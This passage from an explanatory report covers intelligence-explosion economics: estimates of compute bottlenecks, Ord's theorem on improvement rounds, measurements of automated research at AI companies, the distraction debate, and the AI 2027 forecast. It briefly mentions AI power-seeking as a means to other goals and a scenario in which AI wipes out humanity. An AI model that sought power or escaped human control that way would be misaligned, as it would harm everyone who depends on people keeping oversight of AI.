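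The estimate of σ uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time chips became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies responded by using far more computing power per researcher, so the two are probably good substitutes. The estimated σ was 2.58.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, based on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best model. Each of these experiments needs more chips as models grow, so they don't necessarily get cheaper when chips do. This time they estimated σ at −0.10. σ can't be negative in their economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments contributes nothing.

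Better algorithms alone would not remove this bottleneck. They reduce the computing power needed for an experiment, but they also let the company train a better frontier model with the same chips, and the experiments have to keep up with that model.

So the same 27 observations support either a strong feedback loop or almost none. Neither version is easy to believe on its own. If only the raw amount of computing mattered, adding model size to the regression should have left σ unchanged, but σ changed enough to reverse the conclusion. When Whitfill and Wu reran the first version with computing prices calculated differently, σ fell from above 1 to 0.89.

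The version with frontier experiments also has a weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, a ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant for a decade. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. A wrong ratio matters only if the true ratio changed over time, and nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

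Even when chips are a bottleneck, the ceiling may be high. Tom Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, worked through a case in which σ is about 0.83 and found that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30 times. If labour and chips start with equal weight, the ceiling is $2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$:

| σ | Greatest possible speed-up |
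|---|---|
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.71 | 5.7 times |
| 0.50 | 2 times |

The ceiling is extremely sensitive to σ, and the available data aren't enough to distinguish 0.5 from 0.9. A planner who knows only that compute is a bottleneck therefore knows very little about how much software progress could speed up. A ceiling of 30 could still allow 30 years of progress in one year, while a ceiling of 2 would allow only two.

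### The case for a tenfold speed-up

Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, two companies that are trying to automate this research. The paper focuses on software because a company can start using a better program almost at once, whereas a better chip may need a new factory.

The proposed feedback loop begins with the number of AI researchers a company could run. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. In one test of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on work lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million AI researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten. It assumes that a system as good as an expert would cost no more to run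 than today's systems, and that the company would use all its chips for research and none for customers. Even if 20 million were a hundred times too high, the company would have 200,000 AI researchers, compared with the thousands of people leading AI companies employ.

This workforce then produces better AI systems, which expand the workforce again. Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could stop the process: diminishing returns, limited computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that take a long time.

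On diminishing returns, they made a projection from Ho and Whitfill's averages. The growth rate is proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, or $A^{0.39}$, so each doubling of A makes progress 31 percent faster, and each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. Software improvements currently double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. Starting from there:

| Doubling | Length in months | Months since the start | Pace afterwards |
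|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 times |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 2.3 times |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 | 3.9 times |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.1 | 6.6 times |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 11.4 times |

Within about a year and a half of full automation, which has not happened yet, progress would be ten times as fast as it is today. This projection holds only if r stays constant and nothing else slows progress.

The odd value of λ matters a great deal. If both exponents were half as large, with λ at 0.70 and β at about 0.5, r would be exactly the same, but a tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months instead of 17. Software would also have to become more than 130,000 times better than at the start, instead of about 370 times, before progress was ten times faster. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches its physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits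 are. Software might therefore have enough room to improve for the speed-up to happen under one set of exponents but not the other, even though both give the same r.

They rely on Whitfill and Wu for evidence about computing power, which they call mixed. They add that researchers already predict how a method will work on a large model by testing it on very small ones, and that better predictions would reduce the need for large experiments.

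Data could run short sooner, because the supply of text on the Internet will probably grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. In mathematics and coding, developers get around this by letting a model make its own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. The method depends on getting results quickly, so it suits AI research better than biology.

Chan and colleagues have only theory about tasks that are hard to automate. One model they cite shows that automation can overcome its bottlenecks if it spreads quickly enough through both software and hardware research, but nobody has measured which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they matter. Cunningham and colleagues describe how a single such task could produce a "growth spurt" that then fades, for the same reason as in Thorstad's bottleneck argument. If AI can improve only one of two processes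 that each use half the computing power, training will never be more than twice as efficient.

They also have no direct evidence about slow steps. The most important is training, which can take three months or more for a leading model. Developers can improve a finished model without retraining it from scratch, though nobody knows by how much. The last doubling in the table takes two weeks. If a company needs three months to train each new model, it can't double the quality of its software six times in that period by training six models one after another.

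### Ord's theorem

Ord's main result concerns this difficulty. In an equation like $dA/dt = cA^{1+\lambda-\beta}$, every improvement feeds back instantly. Real AI systems improve in rounds, whose length Ord calls the generation time.

In the explosive case, the gain is proportional to the square of capability. If feedback is instant and capability starts at 1, capability becomes infinite after one unit of time. If each round instead takes a fixed three months and adds the square of the current level, capability rises from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 in 15 months. Growth keeps accelerating, but capability never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of rounds fits into any finite period and each adds a finite amount.

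Ord's theorem gives the exact conditions for a singularity in a process made of rounds. If $T_n$ is the length of round n and $\Delta A_n$ is the gain it produces, a singularity occurs if and only if

$\sum T_n \text{ is finite} \quad \text{and} \quad \sum \Delta A_n \text{ is infinite}$

The condition on time is the harder one to meet. If round n takes 1/n years, the rounds shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit. More than 12,000 rounds fit into the first ten years, but only a finite number fit into any finite time, so capability can't pass every finite level in that time, however large the gain from each round. If round n takes 1/n² years, all the rounds together take about 1.64 years, and capability would pass every finite level within that time even if it rose by just one point per round.

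Generation times almost certainly can't shrink to zero, because each experiment takes time to run. Ord allows that an AI could rewrite its own instructions within seconds, but instructions contribute so little to an AI's research ability that the gains would soon run out without a better underlying model. He therefore regards faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity as the default for a strong feedback loop. In the version he finds plausible, progress moves from its present human-paced exponential to a much faster machine-paced one, and later levels off.

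This is reassuring only about infinite progress, which hardly anyone expected. It is useful to planners because the shortest possible round helps set the top speed, and companies can measure how long their rounds take. Estimates of r are less helpful than they look. An r above 1 today is evidence that progress is speeding up now, but Ord also shows that no measurement over a limited stretch of the curve can prove or rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the rest of it.

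### Lumpy ideas and a fixed delay

Li and colleagues used the same exponents, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, to ask how precisely anyone could date the blow-up if the model were true. They stress that their dates are illustrations, not forecasts.

In the smooth equation, an initial growth rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months leads to infinity after 16.65 months. Because growth speeds up during the first doubling, that doubling takes only 3.94 months. If "doubling time" instead means that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the equation reaches infinity after 19 months, more than two months later.

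Randomness makes a much bigger difference. Li and colleagues assumed that progress comes in separate ideas, each arriving after a random wait that gets shorter on average as capability rises. If each idea doubles the quality of the software, the blow-up comes after 19 months on average, with a 5 percent chance that it comes before about 10 months and a 5 percent chance that it comes after about 32. If ideas are smaller and more frequent, the random waits average out and the range narrows. Whether an explosion happens still depends only on whether r is above 1.

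With these large ideas, the forecast doesn't become relatively more precise as the event gets closer. At any moment, the remaining time is 90 percent likely to be between 2.1 and 7.1 times the current expected doubling time. So if a government needs 12 months to put a safeguard in place and wants to be 95 percent sure of finishing in time, it has to start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. The example begins at 4.5 months, so even a government that started on the first day couldn't be that sure.

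Software could also improve a great deal before an observer could prove that progress was accelerating. Li and colleagues derived how many ideas an observer must see to distinguish a rising rate of discovery from a constant one. If each idea improves the software by 5 percent, and the observer accepts a 5 percent chance of error, their formula gives about 45 ideas. By then the software would be nearly nine times better, and almost ten months of a roughly 17-month run would have passed. This assumes the observer sees every idea arrive, but real observers see only papers, product launches and whatever the companies choose to publish.

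The average waiting time for the explosion can mislead too. The explosion is certain whenever r is above 1, but if r might be only barely above 1, the average wait is infinite, because values just over 1 lead to waits so long that they dominate the average. It is therefore better to ask experts for a median date than an expected one.

Finally, Li and colleagues added a fixed delay between making an improvement and putting it to use. Any delay, however short, removes the blow-up, as Ord's theorem implies. Growth remains faster than exponential, and its long-run pace depends on the length of the delay. A rule that made companies wait before using each new model for research would therefore slow such an explosion without preventing very rapid growth.

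### Measurements of automated research

Anthropic and OpenAI now publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote a few percent of approved code at Anthropic in January 2025 and over 80 percent by May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent.

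OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Li and colleagues report that by mid-August, the company measured 3.1 agent-workdays of running time for each human workday. In September, OpenAI published an account of this automation that Fortune (2026) called unusually detailed. The company admitted there that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to fully self-improving AI that follows human intentions.

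These figures show that automation is spreading very quickly, which makes the assumption E = kA less far-fetched than it was in 2025. They don't measure r, because r compares growth in results with growth in effort, and code written and hours run mostly measure effort. The figures could even be evidence against a strong feedback loop, because if a company's use of artificial researchers rises a hundredfold and its algorithms improve no faster than before, the returns to that effort are poor.

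It is also hard to say how much real effort the new workers add. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a note listed in the *Notes* of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies that individual researchers became more than twice as productive. Anthropic's staff estimated their own gain at about four times, while technical workers surveyed by METR estimated theirs at 1.4 to 2 times. METR (2026) notes that the reports behind such figures urge great caution. One reason for caution is that in an earlier METR experiment, AI tools in early 2025 made experienced programmers slower.

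Tests of research skill have similar limits. AI systems generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on problems with a clear score, such as making a training program run faster, but they do poorly on difficult debugging. METR adds that many test problems resemble textbook exercises, so an AI could solve them and still be unable to improve an algorithm that experts have already refined. METR also found that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed a popular automated test.

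Measurements of AI capabilities would provide better evidence about r. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration in three of four such measures. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, caused the acceleration. A new method can speed up progress without any feedback loop, so the finding is weak evidence that r is above 1.

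Estimating r from an acceleration like this also requires knowing how fast research effort grew over the same period. OpenAI's hundredfold figure suggests that part of that effort has been growing very fast lately.

### Lambert's brakes

AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that progress of this kind amounts to an explosion. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, he argues that AI is becoming reliable at many tasks instead of superhuman at a few. He expects success rates on a great many jobs to rise from 1 to 5 percent up to 95 percent, and he expects AI to become far better than people at finding bugs. But he thinks software will "still be software", and that the people and machines building it will face largely the same constraints.

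His prediction that no field would change dramatically was wrong about mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by one internal model, though it soon withdrew three over a sign error. His point about constraints is harder to dismiss, because proving a theorem requires little except thought and a way to check the proof, whereas training a large model requires chips and takes months.

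The remaining weaknesses of AI systems partly support him. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra's *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), which Cunningham and colleagues cite, reports weaknesses in both choosing and carrying out research ideas. These skills would become bottlenecks once coding takes little effort. Neither finding measures r, but the debugging failures show that full automation, on which every calculation of a tenfold speed-up depends, had not arrived by September 2026.

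A commenter on Interconnects who expects a rapid explosion replied that it needn't happen all at once. He argued that if AI can fully automate research engineering within a few years, people working without its help might need only about five more years to automate the rest of AI research. With its help they would presumably need less time, for example one year if it made them five times as fast. The factors Lambert expects to slow progress would then have to do so during that year, on the remaining tasks.

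### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the feedback is already strong enough to keep accelerating progress without more people or chips. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and multiplied three numbers:

$r \times (\text{gain in research productivity per point}) \times 6.5 > 1$

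The 6.5, which comes from past models, means a 1 percent improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points to the score. If r is 1, the condition holds when each extra point makes research at least 15 percent more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that the older model had not helped researchers and accepted the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported for a recent model, although they think it is probably too high. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9 percent per point. A 1 percent improvement in algorithms would then lead to a further improvement of only about 0.6 percent, and the effect would fade. To reach the threshold, the staff would have had to become nearly twelve times as productive.

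But the 9 percent is an average, and the gains probably came late. If they all came with the last nine points, the loop would have been at the threshold by the end. Cunningham and colleagues believe the return has been rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

The result also depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues used a figure of three times a year, but they list other estimates. If research effort triples each year, these change both r and the threshold:

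| Yearly improvement in algorithms | r | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

The bottom row uses the highest published estimate, which covers every stage of development, not only the main training run. If that estimate is right, a gain of 9 percent per point is already enough. If OpenAI's hundredfold increase in agent computing means research effort has been growing much faster than threefold, r is lower and the threshold rises again. The companies have the figures that would narrow this down, including how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and artificial researchers, but have not published them.

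## 2023 to 2026: whether the Singularity takes attention from present harms

Some critics think the question of whether an intelligence explosion is coming already gets too much attention. These critics say that while experts argue about a future superintelligence, existing AI systems lead police to arrest the wrong people, spread false stories and put people out of work. Carrico had made an early version of this criticism, and in 2007 the philosopher Alfred Nordmann made a more careful one.

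### "If" and "then"

In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticised a habit in debates about nanotechnology and human enhancement. A speaker begins with something that might become possible ("if") and ends with a problem that people must deal with now ("then"), forgetting that the "if" was only a possibility. If doctors could stop people from ageing, for example, it would be fair to ask whether withholding the treatment was as bad as murder. Nordmann found people turning this into the claim that anyone who questions the research today is complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to work.

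He considered ethical concern a scarce resource that people should not waste on "incredible futures" while technologies already under development need attention. He cited the response to global warming as a better approach. The public and politicians first asked whether the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it, rather than starting by working out an ethics for life under water.

Nordmann thought graphs like Kurzweil's made remote possibilities look close. One of his examples was research that helps paralysed people communicate through a computer. They could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 in 2006, and according to the minutes of one workshop, they might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020. In 2023 two teams reported brain implants that let patients communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation. The forecast was too early but not absurd.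 Nordmann was right, though, that controlling a device is different from transmitting a thought. The implants pick up the signals the brain produces when a person tries to speak.

Nordmann also objected to Bostrom's claim that anyone who imagines 2050 without human-level AI is making "a big assumption". He thought Bostrom was treating a lack of certainty as a reason to prepare, but Bostrom's caution has held up better than Nordmann's disbelief.

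In 2008 the philosopher Rebecca Roache, who has written papers with Bostrom, replied that ethicists should work on whatever does most to protect what is valuable, rather than only on current or likely problems. She argued that an improbable outcome can deserve preparation if it is bad enough, and that ethicists who refused to speculate could offer scientists no guidance about where research was heading.

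Suppose one danger is certain to kill 10,000 people and another has a 1 percent chance of killing 100 million. The expected loss from the second is a million deaths, a hundred times as many. But where to spend the next hour also depends on how much that hour's work would reduce each danger. If it would remove a ten-thousandth of the first or a ten-millionth of the second, working on the first would save one life and working on the second would save a tenth of a life on average. Stakes and probability matter, as Roache said, but so does whether thinking about a problem early makes any difference to it.

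In *Explorative Nanophilosophy*, Grunwald takes a position between the two. He accepts speculation about future technology if people make clear how much they know, but he calls it exploratory philosophy and doesn't think it counts as applied ethics. An essay on the rights of digital minds, for instance, can be worth reading without being advice to a regulator.

Nordmann's test was whether people had examined the present conditions that determine whether the "if" can come true. Talk of an intelligence explosion mostly failed this test in 2007. It passes much more easily now that researchers measure how much of AI research is done by AI, though the measurements are still inconclusive.

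### The extinction statement

In May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Klainerman finds it paradoxical that people racing to build the technology signed the warning, and traces the fear behind it to Vinge's 1983 essay.

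*Nature* responded in June with an editorial telling people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price asked why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. His title suggests a rule like Roache's, that when the possible bang is big, the bar for taking it seriously should be low.

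The obvious answer to Price's question is that a person, a newspaper or a parliament can do only so much at once. In *The Singularity is Nigh!* (*The Economist*, 2023), the political scientist Henry Farrell described a quarrel between people who worship progress and people who fear godlike machines as an "attention-sucking black hole". His evidence was the British government's AI summit that November. The main event concentrated on existential risk and AI's promise, while other subjects went to a separate "AI Fringe". The technology researcher Rachel Coldicutt then helped organise a "Fringe of the Fringe" on topics that were still missing, such as communities and power.

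### The TESCREAL bundle

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the philosopher Émile Torres make the most ambitious version of the charge. Torres grew up as an evangelical Christian and took up transhumanism after leaving the faith. According to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026), Torres has said that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole" and now identifies as an "ardent apostate".

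In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres grouped seven outlooks under the acronym TESCREAL. Three of them are transhumanism, Extropianism and Singularitarianism. The others are:

- **Cosmism**, in its modern form, looks forward to people spreading through space and becoming new kinds of beings.
- **Rationalism** is the movement for clearer thinking that Yudkowsky started.
- **Effective altruism** uses evidence and reason to do as much good as possible.
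- **Longtermism** holds that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises Gebru and Torres's claims about the bundle's lineage, funding and harm. They argue that all seven outlooks descend from twentieth-century eugenics by way of transhumanism, and that the old attitudes survive in an obsession with IQ. There is certainly a link, since the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. But this ancestry, like the religious one, can't show whether an intelligence explosion is possible, and it is weak evidence of what most transhumanists believe now. Gebru and Torres quote ugly statements by prominent figures, but a few quotations can't show how common such views are.

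They name Musk, Thiel and other very rich people who have together given tens of billions of dollars to the bundle. That total is a poor measure of ideological funding for AI, because effective altruists also spend heavily on things like malaria nets. How the companies began is better evidence. Hassabis met Thiel, an important early investor in DeepMind, through the Singularity Institute's annual conference in 2010. Farrell adds that Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit because they worried about dangerous AI, and that some of its staff later left to start Anthropic because they thought OpenAI cared too little about the dangers.

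These ideas helped start the race, but most of the later investment has a simpler explanation, which is the prospect of profit. That attracts investors whatever their philosophy. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can match people at most mental work, but the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites an agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft defined it as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits.

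The claims about harm are stronger, and they don't depend on the history of eugenics. In the abstract reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly test an "undefined" system like AGI for safety. An engineer can test a bridge because its purpose is known. Developers do test general models on thousands of tasks, but they can't try everything that users will ask. Gebru and Torres also object to the energy such systems use, and to companies that avoid blame by describing their products as if they were people. On DAIR's page, *The TESCREAL Bundle* accuses the movement of using the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

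### Objections to the bundle

Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, agrees that the TESCREAL label refers to something real. Although Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will cause deaths, both assume that AI may soon transform the world and that minds descended from ours could spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would find very similar because both believe in elections and free speech.

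Brennan argues that Torres treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Hughes's surveys support this objection, since most of the transhumanists he asked did not expect a Singularity by 2050. Hughes and Eli Sennesh compared the TESCREAL argument to a conspiracy theory and complained that it ignored the left-wing supporters of each philosophy. Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism* objects that the label lets critics attribute the worst beliefs of any member to the whole group.

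The label "TESCREAList" is also of little use to planners. For example, it doesn't help officials predict who would support a pause in AI development, because it covers both those who would campaign for one and those who would oppose it most strongly.

Brennan writes for *Asterisk*, a magazine close to effective altruism, and is sometimes too forgiving. Brennan rightly observes that movements of all kinds raise funds, talk to governments and court opinion leaders, so doing so is not a sign of conspiracy. But a small, well-funded group can have too much influence on policy without conspiring.

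### What company leaders say

In February 2025, as Klainerman recounts, Musk said that "we are on the event horizon of the singularity". In June, Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Nothing that crosses the event horizon of a black hole can come back. Taken seriously, Altman's metaphor implies that it is too late to decide whether AI should take off, and that the public can only adapt.

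James O'Sullivan's essay "The Politics of Superintelligence" (*Noema*, December 2025) argues that this kind of talk turns questions about bias, jobs and corporate accountability into abstract puzzles about controlling a future machine, and so strengthens the companies that claim to understand it. Dejan Grba (2025) makes a similar case about speculation in general in *Insidious Imaginaries*. He writes that institutes close to the industry spread extreme scenarios and that eager media outlets sensationalize them. He also doubts that technology companies would share the benefits of a Singularity with everyone, given how they behave now.

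Grba is right to ask who would benefit, but he is less reliable on the arguments he wants to dismiss. He says Bostrom never explains how a superintelligence would arise, although *Superintelligence* has a chapter on several possible routes. He also sees no reason why software would make domination its ultimate purpose, but Bostrom worries that software might seek power as a means to a different purpose, as people who want very different things often seek money.

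*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) lists effects that critics attribute to talk of extinction, and asks whether the talk caused them and whether they take attention from present harms. Critics say, for example, that frightening predictions attract investment by making AI look powerful. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted both the investors and the people worried about AI. The paper concedes that talk of extinction could distract if it is very abstract, deals only with AI that doesn't exist and plays down current harms. Altman's remark about the event horizon is abstract, though it is meant to sound exciting, not frightening.

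### What the public worries about

The best evidence on public concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 in Britain. Each participant read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how serious they would be.

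People who read headlines about existential risk became about a quarter of a point more worried about it on a five-point scale. The table compares their ratings of immediate harms with the control group's. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
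|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven estimates suggests distraction. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, though the result narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. When Study 3 repeated the question with more people, the effect disappeared. Its figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a large drop is unlikely. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

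Hoes doesn't seem to have wanted this result as support for the extinction argument. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* complains that she announced it by contrasting current threats with "sci-fi doom". In a more cautious statement to the University of Zurich, she said only that the discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

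That caution is sensible because the participants saw a few headlines once, and years of coverage might affect people differently. Someone can also rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, but an official with only one available researcher has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented. The distraction test also used frightening headlines, so it provides little evidence about the effect of hopeful predictions like Altman's.

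Talk of extinction may not hold people's attention long enough to displace much else. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work on public campaigns, report that such talk has not led to lasting mobilisation. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't see where they fit into the story. Public concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health.

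Coxon's resignation from Anthropic shows that the subject can still draw a large audience. According to Klainerman, his posts got more than 170 million views within days, and politicians began talking about aggressive federal oversight. Whether that interest lasts will be a good test of what Trippenbach and colleagues found.

### Headlines, money and laws

There is little evidence on distraction in the media. Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British newspaper headlines which found that alarmist coverage of AI often took up existential themes. But to show distraction, researchers would need to find that stories about present harms became rarer than they would otherwise have been. That is hard to establish because interest in AI grew so fast after ChatGPT. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" rose after the warnings of spring 2023, but they might have risen more without the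 warnings.

The Ford Foundation increased its funding for two groups that work on AI's present harms. It gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 in 2021 to spend over five years. In August 2023, after the extinction statement, it gave the League $1.33 million for three years, nearly four times as much per year. Its support for Gebru's institute rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's effects on society. But these figures cover only a few donors and don't show how companies divide their own, much larger, research budgets.

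Critics have a better case about summits and public bodies. At the British summit in 2023, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential danger. The organisers said other national and international processes were better suited to bias and misinformation, which is a reasonable division of labour if those processes get enough time and staff. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute clearly set some present harms aside, but it did so to concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks, crime and chemical weapons, which worry many people with no interest in the Singularity.

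*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee warned against letting fears of existential risk distract policymakers. The article agrees that putting existential risk first is a mistake, but doubts that a general focus on immediate harms is adequate for poorer countries. It cites Kenya, where disinformation campaigns were already doing damage before large language models existed.

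Lawmakers seem to have been less distracted. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous future models. Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that talk of hypothetical harms could divert legislators, but she called the order quite comprehensive. Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy. Introducing a bill takes little effort, so a proper test would compare the staff time and number of hearings each subject got before and after May 2023.

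### The opposite charge

People who expect an intelligence explosion soon can reply that attention to present harms uses up the time left to prepare. In Li and colleagues' model, a government that waits for visible acceleration may start on its safeguards too late. Someone harmed by a biased hiring program can complain, and a court can order compensation, but there may be no chance to correct a failure to prepare if the explosion happens before the safeguards are ready.

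Urgent work can displace preparation for later risks. In 2018 and 2019 Britain paused some of its planning for a flu pandemic because it needed the staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. Officials' records make this case convincing because they show which work stopped and why. Nobody has produced similar records showing that rules on deepfakes or hiring software delayed preparations for an intelligence explosion. The claim that present harms take attention from the Singularity needs this kind of evidence and mostly lacks it, as does the reverse claim.

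Brennan thinks the real disagreement between Torres and longtermists is about the facts. Someone who believes AI might wipe out humanity within 30 years will worry more about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change. Much of the argument over distraction is also a disagreement about the facts.

### Measures that serve both concerns

Reducing some of AI's present harms is worthwhile whether or not machines ever improve themselves, so people can act before that question is settled. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the damage AI does now can make other disasters more likely or harder to handle. For example, if recommendation systems spread false claims about vaccines, a severe pandemic becomes harder to stop.

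Independent testing could also address both present harms and the risks of a Singularity. Inspectors with access to a company's models could check whether the models discriminate against job applicants and how much AI research the models can do unaided. Legal protection for employees who report problems would help with both stolen personal data and uncontrolled experiments.

Some of the fiercest opponents in this debate want similar things. Gebru and Torres ask developers to build well-defined systems for particular tasks, and an intelligence explosion would be unlikely if developers built only those. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Yudkowsky, whom Torres counts among the TESCREALists, does too.

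Other measures address only present harms or only the risks of a Singularity. Copyright law can help illustrators get paid without slowing automated research, and a limit on automated research would not help a man jailed because of a faulty face-recognition match.

The two concerns can also conflict. Many researchers who study present harms want companies to release their models openly, so that outsiders can examine them and no single firm controls the technology. But if a released model later proves able to speed up AI research or help someone build a weapon, the company can't take it back from everybody who downloaded it.

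## 2023 to 2026: plans that assume an intelligence explosion and plans that do not

Many decisions about AI, such as whether companies should release powerful models openly, depend partly on guesses about how soon those models could do something dangerous. Since 2023, several groups have turned such guesses into advice that a government could follow. Some expect an intelligence explosion within a few years, while others expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did.

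### A story with dates

The best-known forecast of an intelligence explosion is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates coding early in 2027 and has a superintelligence by the end of the year. In one of the story's two endings, the race continues and AI wipes out humanity. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and keeps control of its AI, which leaves a few executives and officials with enormous power.

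Kokotajlo's team extended existing trends, ran war games and asked experts for criticism. Writing a story forces forecasters to explain how each event leads to the next, but every added detail makes the whole story less likely. If a story has ten events, each 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 percent. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, gives the story perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance of describing its AIs' goals correctly.

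The date in the title was also tentative. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said at publication that Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion, the date he thought it equally likely to come before or after, had already moved to 2028. He kept 2027 because he still thought it the most likely single year and because changing the story would have been annoying.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, list the two men's median dates for AI that is at least as good as top experts at nearly all mental work:

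| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
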